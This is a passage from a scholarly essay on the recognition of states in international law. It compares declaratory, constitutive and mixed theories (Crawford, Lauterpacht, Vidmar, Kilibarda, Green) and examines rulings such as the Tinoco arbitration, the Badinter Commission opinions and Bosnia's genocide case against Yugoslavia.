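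Most of the rights on this list concern a state's own territory, and the list omits others, such as immunity in foreign courts. A lawyer could therefore accept the list and still argue that recognition creates a state's other rights, although the articles on what recognition signifies count against that argument.

The most explicit text is a non-binding resolution of the Institut de Droit international, a society of scholars. *La reconnaissance des nouveaux Etats et des nouveaux gouvernements* (1936) states that recognition has a declaratory effect. It defines recognition as a free act by which states acknowledge that a politically organized society exists on a given territory, independent of every other state and able to observe international law, and show their will to treat it as a member of the international community. A refusal by "one or more" states does not affect the new state's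 existence or the legal effects of that existence. The resolution therefore covers legal as well as political existence, while Article 3 of the Montevideo Convention leaves it open to argument whether legal existence is included. The resolution does not address a refusal by every state.

Under the same resolution, full recognition is irrevocable and lapses only if one of the essential elements of the state disappears for good. A new state that breaks a promise it made in return for recognition is liable for the breach but remains recognized. Recognition also takes effect from the date the state began to exist in fact.

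Declaratory writers disagree about the Institut's rule that recognition is retroactive. Chen thought that only the earlier existence of the state could explain why governments backdate recognition. But if the state already had its rights, there was nothing to backdate. A constitutive writer can also reply that recognition creates the status and sets an earlier starting date for it. Crawford avoids the problem by denying that international law has any rule of retroactivity. He considers late recognition superfluous as far as a state's basic rights are concerned. His position is more consistent with the declaratory theory than the Institut's rule or Chen's use of it.

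### How much the four criteria require

If meeting the criteria is enough, the criteria have to separate states from other communities, and Craven doubts that they do. The population criterion excludes almost no community. The League of Nations rejected Liechtenstein in 1920, formally because it had handed some customs and postal duties to Austria, but partly because of unease about its size. The UN has since admitted Liechtenstein, Monaco, Nauru and Palau, each with far fewer than a million people. The criterion also cannot mean a body of citizens, since a state confers its nationality only after it exists.

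The territory criterion is just as easy to meet if it requires only some land under the community's control. Vatican City has less than half a square kilometre, and Albania joined the League of Nations in 1920 before its frontiers were fixed. A stricter reading would require a rightful claim to the land. But existing states claim almost all the habitable land in the world, so on that reading hardly any territory could break away without its parent state's consent. Craven concludes that the criteria require either too little or too much.

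A declaratory writer can answer that population and territory were never meant to rule out many claimants to statehood. A government has to govern some people in some place, and the main test is whether it really governs them. Crawford argued in his earlier book that government is the most important of the four criteria because the others depend on it.

The Congo is the obvious test of whether a state needs effective government. Belgium hurriedly granted it independence in 1960, and public order soon broke down. Katanga tried to secede, Belgian troops returned, and a UN mission stayed until 1964. Crawford could hardly imagine anything less like effective government, yet he had no doubt that the Congo was a state.

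He considered three explanations: that other governments had recognized it too early, that their recognition had made it a state although it did not qualify, or that the requirement of government is sometimes less strict. He preferred the last, because recognition could not wrong anyone once Belgium had withdrawn its claim. A seceding territory needs stable control because it has to overcome its parent state's claim.

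This account of the Congo is sensible, but it changes what effectiveness means. It makes the degree of control a government needs depend on who else has a right to the territory, a legal question that nobody can answer by measuring control. The Congo Free State, which covered most of today's Congo, had benefited from the same leniency. It won recognition in 1885 with little control on the ground because the powers acknowledged no earlier sovereign there.

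Craven remarks that the fourth criterion, capacity to enter into relations with other states, seems to be a conclusion rather than a starting point. Reading it as independence keeps recognition out of the test, and the Institut's wording, "independent of every other state", suits that purpose better than the Montevideo phrase. The test still requires judgement, because a parent state will normally insist that it retains authority over the community.

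### Who applies the criteria

Craven's main objection is that declaratory writers hold that law governs the creation of states but leave nobody to apply that law. They treat recognition as a political act that each government may perform or withhold as it likes.

Chen conceded that the lack of a central authority is a problem for both theories. But he argued that under the declaratory theory, unlike the constitutive theory, a state begins to exist at a time that can be determined objectively, even if some governments notice later than others.

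Ian Brownlie went further and denied that recognition deserved its own theory. He complained that theory obscured the subject "like a bank of fog on a still day". Successive editions of his textbook, which Crawford later took over, treat recognition as an ordinary case of consent and acquiescence between states.

Crawford compares disputes over statehood to disputes over territory. When two states claim the same land, a court looks at everything each has done there, and one party's statement that it does not "recognize" the other's title usually carries very little weight. He sees no reason to treat statehood differently. An international tribunal can find that a state exists even if the opposing party has never recognized it. On this view, recognition by other governments is evidence of statehood and opens the way to formal relations, but it is not a condition of statehood.

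This is a good answer where the facts are clear, but Chen's confidence that the time can be ascertained objectively is harder to share in borderline cases. A rebel government may gain control of a country district by district over eighteen months, and the criteria do not identify the day on which it has enough control. Equally vague standards, such as reasonable care, work in domestic law because judges settle the doubtful cases. Few disputes about statehood reach a judge, so the reactions of other governments may be almost the only evidence in doubtful cases. The two theories then become hard to tell apart in practice.

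### Whether an ignored status is worth having

Crawford concedes that a state's existence "is of little worth" unless the community of nations accepts it. He writes that there is little value in asserting that Taiwan or Somaliland is a state if no one will engage with it on that basis. Constitutive writers go further and call such an assertion meaningless.

Chen replied that a right can exist even when its holder has no ready means of enforcing it, as every legal system accepts. States that break off diplomatic relations lose the normal channels for pressing claims against each other, but nobody concludes that either has stopped being a legal person. Soviet Russia in its early years had almost no diplomatic relations but was still a state. An unrecognized state may even be able to retaliate. In 1861 the new Kingdom of Italy withdrew the permits of German consuls working there, which compelled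 recognition.

Some writers classed as declaratory, such as Alphonse Rivier, held that a new state has its rights from the start but is assured of exercising them only after recognition. Chen rejected this compromise because a personality whose rights nobody can exercise would be "devoid of meaning". His criticism is fair, but it shows how much the declaratory theory needs some rights that a state can exercise without anyone else's cooperation.

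Crawford distinguishes the basic obligations of state relations from optional acts such as exchanging ambassadors. On this view, an unrecognized state can insist that others leave it alone, but not that they deal with it. The right to be left alone may be a poor sort of independence for a small country that needs loans and export markets, but it matters a great deal to one with an aggressive neighbour, provided that other governments treat an attack as unlawful.

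### Conditions of legality

The four criteria do not address how a community acquired its territory and government, which became a serious omission once states had outlawed aggressive war.

Chen wrote that a state's rights come from its actual supremacy over a territory and its people, which allows it to put physical pressure on anyone who disregards those rights. He also held that an illegal act cannot produce legal benefits for the wrongdoer unless the injured party accepts the result or the law changes. These positions are difficult to combine, because if supremacy is the source of rights, it should not matter how someone achieved it. Chen saw this problem and appealed to a "higher law" against which lawyers can test what states do. He thought the declaratory theory already presupposed such a law.

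The ban on force now works as a further condition for statehood. After Japan set up Manchukuo, a League of Nations commission of inquiry found that Japan had broken its treaty obligations and that Manchukuo remained largely under Japanese control. Manchukuo therefore failed both the old test of independence and the new test of legality, so it is impossible to tell from this case which failure was decisive. Northern Cyprus is a somewhat clearer example, since governments have refused to recognize it mainly because it grew out of Turkey's military intervention in 1974.

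The same ban protects existing states that have lost all control of their territory. Iraq displaced Kuwait's government in 1990, but the Security Council authorized war on the basis that Kuwait was still a state. Many governments never accepted that the Soviet Union had lawfully annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, and in 1991 the European Community welcomed the restoration of their independence.

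Self-determination can make statehood easier or harder to achieve. In a 1970 declaration, the UN General Assembly gave a colony's territory a status "separate and distinct" from that of the state administering it. A colony that became independent therefore took no territory belonging to that state, which removes the difficulty about rightful title. The right to self-determination also helps explain why countries with weak governments, such as the Congo, could qualify as states. It had the opposite effect in Rhodesia, where a white minority government declared independence from Britain in 1965. That government was firmly in control, but the UN called on states not to recognize it.

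In his earlier book, Crawford reconciles these cases by treating effectiveness as one legal principle among several. Peremptory rules, which states cannot set aside by agreement, can prevent an effective government from founding a state, while a right of self-determination can make up for weak control.

Some demands that governments make of new states have not become conditions of statehood. In guidelines adopted in 1991, the European Community asked new states in eastern Europe to respect democracy, human rights and minorities. Its members then recognized Croatia although their legal advisers had found that it did not fully comply, and withheld recognition from Macedonia because Greece objected to its name. Such inconsistent practice is weak evidence that the law required new states to meet these demands.

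### What is left of a theory of fact

Given these additions, Craven asks whether effectiveness still means much except as an after-the-fact explanation. The European Community's members recognized Croatia and Bosnia in 1992 while each government controlled only part of its territory. Abkhazia and Katanga claimed independence, but neither won general acceptance. It is hard to find a new state that others accepted simply because it had achieved independence in practice.

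Bangladesh and Eritrea come closest to gaining statehood by meeting the criteria alone, but even there commentators tend to look for another reason. They compare Pakistan's rule over Bangladesh with colonial rule, or argue that Ethiopia had seized Eritrea unlawfully. Robert Jackson, a political scientist, uses "quasi-states" for former colonies that received legal independence before they could govern themselves.

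The declaratory theory fails if it means that power over people and land is enough for statehood. Vattel's definition cannot account for an effective government that the law refuses to accept, and Chen's remarks about physical pressure are equally out of date. The version that Brownlie and Crawford defend is much stronger, because they never claimed that statehood was purely a matter of fact. Adding a legal condition for statehood does not let foreign governments decide whether a state exists, just as requiring every company to have a lawful purpose would not let a company's competitors decide whether it exists.

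These additions still create a difficulty, because they require legality to be a condition of statehood itself. If an unlawful but effective entity were already a state, then on the declaratory theory refusing to recognize it would be only a sanction and could not take away its statehood. Crawford therefore has to say that Rhodesia was not a state, although its government ran the country for fourteen years. Chen had objected that the constitutive theory creates a legal vacuum wherever governments withhold recognition, and the declaratory theory risks creating a similar vacuum here. Its supporters have to fill it as their opponents do, by relying on the parent state's title, the ban on force and the rights of the inhabitants.

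The added conditions also require more judgement than the original four. Observers can often agree on who controls a capital city even when they disagree about whether a war was lawful or which group counts as a people. Courts seldom have the chance to rule on such questions. The General Assembly and the Security Council have answered many of them, and both are made up of representatives of existing states.

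## Theories that combine criteria and recognition

Several writers accept that governments, not courts, decide most doubtful claims to statehood. These writers ask what the law requires of governments making that decision, or in which cases the decision makes a legal difference.

### Lauterpacht's duty to recognize

Hersch Lauterpacht edited Oppenheim's treatise but rejected its view that governments may recognize whom they like. In *Recognition of States in International Law*, Lauterpacht (1944) argued that to recognize a community is to declare that it meets the legal conditions of statehood, and that existing states have a duty to make this declaration once the conditions are present. As in Kelsen's theory, each government has to decide for itself whether the conditions are present, but Lauterpacht held that it does so as an organ of international law and may not simply consult its own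 interests.

Under this theory, recognition declares the existing fact that a community has a people, territory and independent government, but it constitutes the community's full rights and duties as a state. These arise between two states only when one recognizes the other. Until then, the community has only the rights that others have conceded to it or that rest on "compelling rules of humanity and justice".

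In the hypothetical case of Orvia, State B would break the law by refusing to recognize Orvia, provided that the parent state had no real prospect of recovering the territory. Until B recognized it, Orvia probably could not claim state immunity for its bank account in B's capital, but it could still object if B's soldiers killed its civilians.

Lauterpacht complained that both older theories denied any duty to recognize. He found this stranger in declaratory writers, who held that a new community was entitled to many of the consequences of recognition but not to recognition itself. He blamed positivism, by which he meant the doctrine that a state's own will is the only source of its obligations. Oppenheim's argument from consent rests on the same doctrine.

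Lauterpacht criticised the treatment of recognition as a matter of policy by comparing it with the old law of war. Before the General Treaty for the Renunciation of War of 1928, a state at peace had to respect its neighbours' independence and dignity, and detailed rules limited the reprisals it could take against them. Yet it could lawfully declare war whenever it chose, then conquer and annex a neighbour, so its duties lasted only as long as it was willing to accept them. Lauterpacht thought that discretion over recognition had the same effect, because a government could escape all the duties of respect owed to a state by refusing to recognise a community as one, or possibly by withdrawing recognition.

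He saw the same danger in the recognition of governments and gave an extreme American example. The United States had not recognized the government under which Costa Rica declared war on Germany. In 1919 Secretary of State Robert Lansing advised President Wilson that this government was "legally nonexistent" for the United States. In Washington's view, therefore, Costa Rica and Germany could not be at war, and signing the Treaty of Versailles with Costa Rica was out of the question.

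The comparison with the law of war shows that discretion is dangerous, but not that the law had removed that discretion. The law of war did have a gap, and states had to make a treaty to narrow it. They had made no such general treaty about recognition. Lauterpacht answered that lawyers should not assume such a damaging gap without overwhelming proof, and that the practice of governments was evidence against one.

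### Whether governments accept such a duty

Part of Lauterpacht's evidence was the rule against premature recognition, which implies some legal test for when recognition becomes permissible. He doubted that the facts that made recognition permissible towards the parent state differed from those that made it due to the new state. President McKinley seemed to treat the two tests as one in 1898, when he said that recognition was "not due to a revolted dependency" until the danger of its reconquest had entirely passed.

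Kunz replied that the law can determine who may vote and punish illegal voting without requiring anyone to vote. This seems right. If international law treats the parent state's title as extinct, that is a reason to think the new community has gained a status, as declaratory writers claim, but it does not follow that foreign governments must announce that status.

Lauterpacht's more direct evidence came from what governments had written. He conceded that they seldom mentioned a duty to recognize, but argued that this was because they often had to defend recognition against an angry parent state and rarely had reason to discuss what they owed the rebels. In 1825 Canning asked the Spanish minister in London whether any nation had ever held that "no circumstances and no time" could entitle a de facto government to recognition. The year before, London merchants had petitioned for recognition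 of the Latin American republics on the ground that those states were entitled to it.

But Canning had also written in 1822 that a power other than Spain could give or withhold recognition "at its own good Pleasure". Lauterpacht read this as a refusal to let Spain control the decision. The context supports him, because Canning was explaining why a mediator should not make its recognition depend on Spain's. Canning's remark that British interests "loudly prescribed" closer commercial relations with the new states is harder to dismiss. Lauterpacht argued that such remarks did not seriously affect the view that recognition was due, because they mainly showed that Britain was not meddling for the sake of it.

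He also believed that probably no government had ever deliberately claimed, on the record, that recognizing a state was a matter of grace or expediency. If that was true in 1944, it soon changed. When Syria criticized the United States for recognizing Israel so quickly in 1948, the American delegate Warren Austin answered that no country on earth could question the sovereignty of the United States in performing "that high political act". Kunz also reports that the United States entered a reservation to a Pan-American draft treaty that would have given de facto governments a right to recognition. Its representative said that existing international law contained no adequate basis for a duty to recognize them.

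Kunz also argued that if governments had a duty to recognize, recognizing late would be a wrong. He gave several examples of conduct, and asked whether Lauterpacht really thought the United States had committed a wrong by ignoring an effective Soviet government for so long. He also objected that Lauterpacht had relied on British and American documents and called the result the practice of states.

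The examples of conduct are weaker evidence than Kunz supposed. Most of them, including Bolivia in 1943, Argentina in 1944 and China after the Communist victory, concern new governments of states whose existence nobody doubted. The examples may also show only that states broke a duty they had. The American denials are much stronger evidence, because custom depends on what states accept as law, and here a major power explicitly rejected the duty.

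Capps (2012) nevertheless defends Lauterpacht's theory as a plausible legal doctrine, while acknowledging that it has had relatively little support. The defence relies on Lauterpacht's method of interpretation, which treats legal doctrine as an expression of the international community's basic commitments and interprets day-to-day practice in light of them. Kunz had already rejected this method. He thought a scholar should state the law as a judge would, whether he liked it or not, and accused Lauterpacht of letting an ethical wish decide what he found in the practice. The duty to recognize has too little support to count as existing law. It is more attractive as a proposal for changing the law, though the American lawyer Philip Jessup remarked that a right to recognition would give "slight satisfaction" without any machinery to enforce it.

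### Whether the duty turns the theory into its rival

Crawford raises a separate objection, which would hold even if governments accepted the duty to recognize. The duty can arise only when a community already meets the criteria for statehood, and it would seem to be owed to that community. The community then has a right before anyone has recognized it, so it must already have some legal personality, acquired by meeting the criteria. Crawford concludes that a constitutive theory that includes this duty is the declaratory theory "viewed from a different perspective".

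Crawford remarks in passing that Lauterpacht did not say the duty to recognize was owed to the new community. But in the 1944 article Lauterpacht writes of "the obligation to the community asking for recognition", which strengthens Crawford's argument.

Even so, the two theories differ over the rights of an unrecognized community. Lauterpacht gives it a right to be recognized and some basic protection, but not the other rights of a state, whereas Crawford thinks it already has all the basic rights of a state. If B seized Orvia's bank account, Crawford could say that B had violated a state's immunity, while Lauterpacht could complain only that B should have recognized Orvia earlier. Crawford does show, however, that Lauterpacht cannot consistently say that recognition creates all of a state's legal personality.

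### Vidmar: the effect depends on how the state arises

Lauterpacht held that recognition has the same effect in every case. Vidmar (2012) argues in *Explaining the Legal Effects of Recognition* that the effect may depend on how the new state comes about.

When a parent state agrees to a separation and nobody has acquired territory unlawfully, Vidmar considers the declaratory theory the only plausible explanation. In Sudan, for example, the 2005 peace agreement provided for a six-year interim period and a referendum in the south. President Omar al-Bashir endorsed the result, and South Sudan became independent on 9 July 2011 and joined the UN five days later. Montenegro left its union with Serbia in 2006 under an article of their joint constitution that let either member hold a referendum on secession after three years. In both cases the parent state had given up its claim to the territory,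 so recognition did not have to overcome a competing title.

A province that secedes against its parent state's will is in a different legal position. The UN General Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations affirmed self-determination, but said it did not authorize or encourage the break-up of states that respect equal rights and have a government representing the whole people. On a common view, international law does not forbid a province to attempt secession, but does not entitle it to independence. A province that wins control of its territory therefore still faces the parent state's legal claim. Vidmar argues that recognition could be constitutive in these circumstances, at least if states grant it collectively, but he does not suggest that every state needs recognition to exist.

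Under Vidmar's theory, recognition by State A alone would probably not settle the status of Orvia, whose parent state still claims the land, but recognition by most of the world might. The theory therefore has the old problem of how many recognitions are enough, though only for contested secessions.

Vidmar makes a similar but weaker argument about entities that arise through unlawful force. States have a duty not to recognize these entities, and he thinks such rules presuppose that recognition could have had a legal effect. But the law forbids people to buy stolen goods, even though the purchase does not make them the owner, because buyers encourage thieves. A ban on recognition could likewise discourage unlawful force even if recognition never created a state.

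The theory explains well why lawyers find South Sudan an easy case and Kosovo a hard one. But how a state arises is not always a plain fact. When Yugoslavia broke up, an arbitration commission set up by the European Community and its members decided in November 1991 that the federation was dissolving, in which case no parent state would be left to object to Croatia's independence. The government in Belgrade maintained that Serbia and Montenegro continued the old Yugoslavia, which would have made Croatia a breakaway province. It held to this claim for years before joining the UN as a new member in 2000. Other governments' reactions helped settle which description was correct, so Vidmar's test can depend on the same reactions whose effect it is meant to explain.

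According to Green, Rowan Nicholson holds that effective control of territory and population is generally enough to create a state, but that recognition can also create one where effective control is missing. On that view, the Congo could have become a state in 1960 because other governments recognized it, an explanation that Crawford considered and rejected.

### Kilibarda: recognition as one route to opposability

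Kilibarda thinks it more useful to ask whether B has to treat Orvia as a state than whether Orvia is a state in the absolute. In legal terms, the question is whether Orvia's statehood is opposable to B. He takes this approach from Jean Charpentier, who argued in a French thesis published in 1956 that governments recognize a legal fact that requires them to change their behaviour. Kilibarda's conclusion is very different from that of Charpentier, who held that recognition had nothing to do with whether statehood was opposable.

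Under Kilibarda's theory, a lawyer first looks for a specific rule that obliges B to treat Orvia as a state. UN membership can create one, and he argues that self-determination can too, where a people has a right to independence. If such a rule exists, B must comply with it whether or not it has recognized Orvia, and any later recognition is declaratory. If none exists, the lawyer applies the principle that every state is free to choose with whom it enters legal relations. Orvia's statehood then binds B only if B recognizes it, so recognition is constitutive between the two. Kilibarda believes that a specific rule exists in many cases today, perhaps most, but he still treats the need for recognition as the legal default.

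Kilibarda's example is Bangladesh, which seceded from Pakistan in 1971. Both countries became UN members, and he reasons that the Charter therefore obliged Pakistan to treat Bangladesh as a state some time before Pakistan recognized it. Pakistan could not, for instance, have invaded Bangladesh and claimed that the Charter's ban on force did not protect a fellow member.

The reasoning is clear, but the dates do not fit. Pakistan recognized Bangladesh in February 1974, and Bangladesh joined the UN only on 17 September of that year. Pakistan had therefore already recognized Bangladesh by the time the Charter bound the two states as fellow members.

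The corrected dates make the case a harder test of the theory. Pakistan's army in the east surrendered in December 1971, and for the next two years Bangladesh had neither Pakistan's recognition nor a seat at the UN, where China vetoed its application in August 1972. Kilibarda would need some other rule for this period. One candidate is membership of the World Health Organization, which Bangladesh joined in May 1972 and to which Pakistan also belonged. But Crawford warns that the general test of statehood does not necessarily apply to membership of the UN's specialized agencies, and cites Palestine's admission to UNESCO in 2011. The other candidate is self-determination, but lawyers disagree about whether it gave the people of East Pakistan, which was not a colony in the usual sense, a right to independence. If neither rule applied, Pakistan had no duty to treat Bangladesh as a state until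 it chose to, which declaratory lawyers would find very hard to accept.

Morocco and Mauritania illustrate Kilibarda's argument better. Morocco claimed the whole of Mauritania and refused to accept its independence from France in 1960. Mauritania joined the UN in 1961, but Morocco did not recognize it until 1969. During those eight years both were parties to the Charter, so Morocco owed Mauritania the Charter's duties without having recognized it. (Since Mauritania had been a colony, self-determination would have supported the same conclusion.)

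Kilibarda acknowledges that his theory leaves some cases open. He could not establish whether existing law automatically obliges third states to accept a separation to which the parent state has consented, and offers only his own opinion. Vidmar considers this the easy case. The disagreement would have affected South Sudan for the five days between its independence and its admission to the UN, if any government had raised the issue. Kilibarda also thinks it impossible to know, under current law, whether unrecognized states help to make customary law, or how to classify a war between two states if the statehood of one is not opposable to the other.

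The default is the most disputable part of the theory. Kilibarda finds no general rule on the effect of recognition, so he concludes that each government remains free to choose. But customary law already requires states to respect the territory and independence of other states. A declaratory lawyer can argue that this is the missing rule, which would leave only the question of whether Orvia is a state.

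Kilibarda can reply that governments have never settled who counts as a state for this purpose, as their selective use of the Montevideo criteria shows. But if the law is unclear, someone has to bear the risk. Kilibarda's default places it on the new community, which may be invaded or ignored. The opposite default would place it on existing states, which might owe duties to an entity that turned out not to be a state. The concept of opposability does not determine which default lawyers should adopt.

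### Erman: two kinds of fact

The political theorist Eva Erman argues that both older theories confuse empirical facts with social facts. An empirical fact, such as the height of a mountain, holds whatever people think about it. A social fact holds because people treat it as holding. For example, a banknote is money because people accept it as money. Orvia's statehood is a social fact, whereas the size of its population is an empirical one.

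Declaratory writers are mistaken if they suppose that an observer could find a state in the world as a census-taker finds inhabitants. Vattel comes close to supposing this. Constitutive writers can make the same mistake by treating an act of recognition as producing a state by itself, because the act has meaning only within a practice that other governments share.

The distinction clarifies some loose language, but careful versions of both theories already allow for it. Crawford treats statehood as a legal status, and Kelsen denied that bare facts have any legal effect. The distinction also does not show whose acceptance matters. A statute can make a banknote legal tender throughout a country, even for a shopkeeper who dislikes it, whereas two traders can agree between themselves to accept shells. Statehood could be either kind of social fact, and lawyers would still have to decide which.

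### Green: a genuine political community

Alex Green (2024) also thinks that lawyers have been asking the wrong question. In *The Making of States*, he proposes that they ask which account of the law should be supported by state practice, rather than which one can be, as long as the answer fits existing practice to a plausible degree.

Green sets two conditions for a new state. It must be a "genuine political community", meaning a collective in which people can act in certain ethically valuable ways, and it must emerge in a way consistent with the ethical importance of individual political action. Green uses these conditions to justify established legal rules, including the requirement of effective government and the ban on creating states by unlawful force. People can hardly conduct a political life together if no authority keeps order, and a foreign army that creates a new state overrides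 the political choices of those who live there.

Green calls this method "rational reconstruction", a term from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and borrows from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin the idea that a good interpretation must both fit a practice and justify it. Among international lawyers, Green traces the approach to Lauterpacht, who admired a "workable synthesis of natural law and State practice". A critic can therefore say of Green, as Kunz said of Lauterpacht, that the theory describes the law as it ought to be. Green answers that choosing between rival readings of the practice requires something beyond the practice itself.

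That answer is partly persuasive, because decades of argument about the same cases have not produced agreement. But moral argument may not do better. Governments disagree about what makes political life valuable at least as much as they disagree about who controls a capital, and Green accepts that the arguments will remain open to dispute.

The first condition might also allow the kind of abuse that the standard of civilization did. Green's condition need not be as narrow as that standard, because it concerns what people can do together, which many kinds of institution might make possible. But if foreign governments apply it, a community like Orvia would depend on them to judge its politics more fairly than Westlake judged the Makololo's.

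### How the theories compare

The theories differ most over who decides whether an entity is a state and how much discretion they have. Some entries in the last column are inferences, because Vidmar and Green write mainly about how states begin.

| Theory | Who decides | Discretion | Whether status can be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppenheim (constitutive) | Each existing state, for itself | Wide | Not through withdrawal of recognition |
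| Crawford (declaratory) | The law, which governments and courts apply | None over statehood, but wide over diplomatic relations | Not through other states' refusal to recognize |
| Lauterpacht | Each existing state, as an organ of international law | None once the community meets the criteria | Presumably only if the community stops meeting the criteria |
| Vidmar | The law after a separation by consent; possibly states collectively after a unilateral secession | None over statehood after consent; some in a contested secession, unless the law forbids recognition | After a separation by consent, presumably not through withdrawal of recognition |
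| Kilibarda | A specific rule where one applies; otherwise each existing state, for itself | Only where no specific rule applies | Not through withdrawal of recognition while a specific rule applies; less certain where recognition is the only basis |
| Green | The law, interpreted in the light of moral reasons | None over whether the conditions hold | Presumably not through a change of policy abroad |

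Under Lauterpacht's theory, a government must recognize a community that qualifies as a state, but the same government judges whether the community qualifies, and it may have trade or an alliance at stake. Lauterpacht considered this arrangement second best to an impartial international body, and proposed that states should at least recognize new members collectively. Kunz thought the proposal had little chance of success because the United States usually declined to take part in joint recognition.

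## What international and national courts have ruled

Lauterpacht would have preferred an impartial international body to decide which communities are states. Courts and arbitrators have occasionally come close to doing so, but nearly always to settle another question, such as who owned a gasworks or whether a treaty applied. A holding is a ruling that the judges needed to decide the case. Their other statements about the law, including several of the best-known quotations about recognition, are passing remarks, which deserve less weight because the outcome did not depend on them.

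### Two arbitrations from the 1920s

Federico Tinoco, whose government Lansing called legally nonexistent, seized power in Costa Rica in January 1917 and governed for about thirty months. After he fell, the restored congress cancelled his government's contracts. Britain then brought claims on behalf of a bank that had lent the regime money and an oil company that held a concession from it. Costa Rica replied that Tinoco had never headed a real government, and that Britain could not rely on his acts because it had refused to recognize him. The two countries submitted the dispute to William Howard Taft, the Chief Justice of the United States, as sole arbitrator.

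Taft rejected both arguments in 1923. In the passage that Crawford quotes, he treated non-recognition as evidence whose weight depends on the reason for it. If foreign governments refuse recognition because they have found that a regime lacks control, their refusal is good evidence of that. But the United States had refused because Tinoco came to power in a coup, so its refusal revealed little about whether he controlled the country. Taft concluded that he did, and that non-recognition for any reason "cannot outweigh the evidence disclosed by this record". He also held that Britain's own refusal to recognize the regime did not bar its claim.

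This is declaratory reasoning, and Taft used it to reject a defence that would have ended the case. But Britain then lost both claims on other grounds. The bank had known that Tinoco would spend the money on himself abroad, and the oil concession was invalid under Tinoco's own constitution. The result would have been much the same if Taft had accepted Costa Rica's defence. The award also concerned a government, since nobody doubted that Costa Rica was a state. It therefore counts more against Lauterpacht, who applied his theory to governments as well, than against a constitutive writer who confines the theory to new states.

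*Deutsche Continental Gas-Gesellschaft v Polish State* (1929) concerned Poland, then a new state. The Treaty of Versailles allowed Poland to liquidate German property in its territory, and Poland used this power against a German company with a gasworks in Warsaw. The company argued that the power did not extend to Warsaw because Poland's eastern frontier was still unsettled when the treaty came into force. The German-Polish Mixed Arbitral Tribunal, set up under the treaty, rejected this argument. It reasoned that a state can exist before its borders are exactly drawn, provided that its territory is reasonably definite and it actually exercises independent authority there.

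The arbitrators added that recognition is merely declaratory, not constitutive, and that a state exists by itself. This statement clearly endorses the declaratory theory, but it was broader than the case required because Germany had recognized Poland in the Treaty of Versailles. The arbitrators also based it on the opinion of most writers, so citing the award as further support for those writers partly counts the same evidence twice. The holding on borders is more secure, and it supports the declaratory reading of the territory criterion.

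### The Badinter Commission's dates

Robert Badinter, the president of France's Constitutional Council, chaired the European Community's arbitration commission on Yugoslavia. Its other members were the presidents of the German, Italian, Spanish and Belgian constitutional courts. The commission gave legal opinions to the peace conference on Yugoslavia, which was not bound to follow them.

The conference's chairman asked whether the republics that had declared independence were seceding from Yugoslavia, as Serbia maintained, or whether the whole federation was breaking up. In Opinion 1, of 29 November 1991, the commission first held, as general principles, that the existence or disappearance of a state is a question of fact and that recognition by other states has purely declaratory effects. It then found that the federation was "in the process of dissolution", because four of the six republics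 had chosen independence and the federal institutions could no longer represent the republics or enforce a ceasefire.

In Opinion 8, of 4 July 1992, the commission found that Yugoslavia's dissolution was complete and that the old state no longer existed. It repeated that recognition has only declaratory value, but added that recognition and membership of international organizations are evidence that other states believe the new entity exists. It relied on such evidence, noting that most of the new states had recognized one another and that UN resolutions referred to the "former" Yugoslavia. The commission therefore used other governments' reactions to help establish that the old state had ceased to exist, although under its own theory that fact did not depend on them. Taft had also treated recognition as evidence, but he had a separate record of who governed Costa Rica.

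Exact dates became an issue when the successor states had to divide Yugoslavia's property and debts. Vidmar sets out the dates the commission chose in Opinion 11 of 16 July 1993. The last column of the table shows when each state was admitted to the UN, for comparison.

| State | Date of statehood | What happened on that date | UN admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenia | 8 October 1991 | A European moratorium on its declaration of independence expired | 22 May 1992 |
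| Croatia | 8 October 1991 | The same moratorium expired | 22 May 1992 |
| Macedonia | 17 November 1991 | It adopted a new constitution | 8 April 1993 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 6 March 1992 | It proclaimed the result of its referendum | 22 May 1992 |
| Federal Republic of Yugoslavia (Serbia and Montenegro) | 27 April 1992 | It adopted a new constitution | 1 November 2000 |

These dates support the declaratory theory better than the general statements in Opinions 1 and 8. The commission had to choose specific dates, and it could have used the dates of recognition. The Community's members recognized Slovenia and Croatia only on 15 January 1992, more than three months after the date in Opinion 11. Macedonia waited almost a year and a half for a seat at the UN, yet the commission treated it as a state throughout that time.

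The commission's dates fit the Montevideo criteria less well, because they follow formal acts of the new states or the end of a promised delay rather than effective control. The commission dated the statehood of Croatia and Slovenia to 8 October 1991, when a delay demanded by the European Community ran out. Neither state gained control of anything that day. Croatia was losing a war on its own territory, and Yugoslav jets had bombed the seat of its government in Zagreb the day before. Macedonia had declared independence in September 1991 and Bosnia in October, but the commission dated their statehood to later constitutional events.

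Opinion 11 is also difficult to reconcile with Opinion 1, in which the commission said on 29 November 1991 that the old Yugoslavia retained its international personality. If Croatia had already been a state for seven weeks by then, it had apparently left a state that still existed, which is normally called secession. The commission could reply that dissolution takes time and that republics may leave at different stages, but that would make it harder to distinguish dissolution from a series of secessions, which has different legal consequences under Vidmar's theory.

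### Bosnia's case against Yugoslavia

In March 1993 Bosnia sued the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia at the International Court of Justice under the Genocide Convention. Yugoslavia objected that the convention could not have applied between them before the Dayton agreement of December 1995, when they first recognized each other. The objection closely resembles Orvia and State B's hypothetical dispute over a multilateral treaty, and a decision on it would have tested the two theories directly.

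In 1996 the Court rejected the objection. It held that Bosnia could become a party to the convention because it had joined the UN in May 1992, and the convention is open to any UN member. The judges reasoned that even if the convention had begun to apply between the two countries only in December 1995, Bosnia could file the same claim again. They said they did not need to settle what effect non-recognition has on relations between parties to a multilateral treaty.

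Crawford reads the case as a sign that the Court has at least tacitly accepted the declaratory view. The result reasonably supports that inference, but the judges had explicitly left the question open. Their answer about refiling is also consistent with the constitutive view if recognition can be retroactive, since the new claim would have covered events before 1995.

The later judgments in this litigation are better evidence. In 2007 the Court held that Serbia, as the continuation of the Federal Republic, had breached its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica. The killings took place in July 1995, five months before Bosnia and Yugoslavia recognized each other. On the extreme constitutive theory, it is hard to see how Yugoslavia could have owed Bosnia anything under the convention at that time. A constitutive theorist can answer that states owe the duty to prevent genocide to all parties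 to the convention jointly, so it would have existed whether or not Bosnia was one. But this does not so easily explain why Bosnia was entitled to a judgment for the breach.

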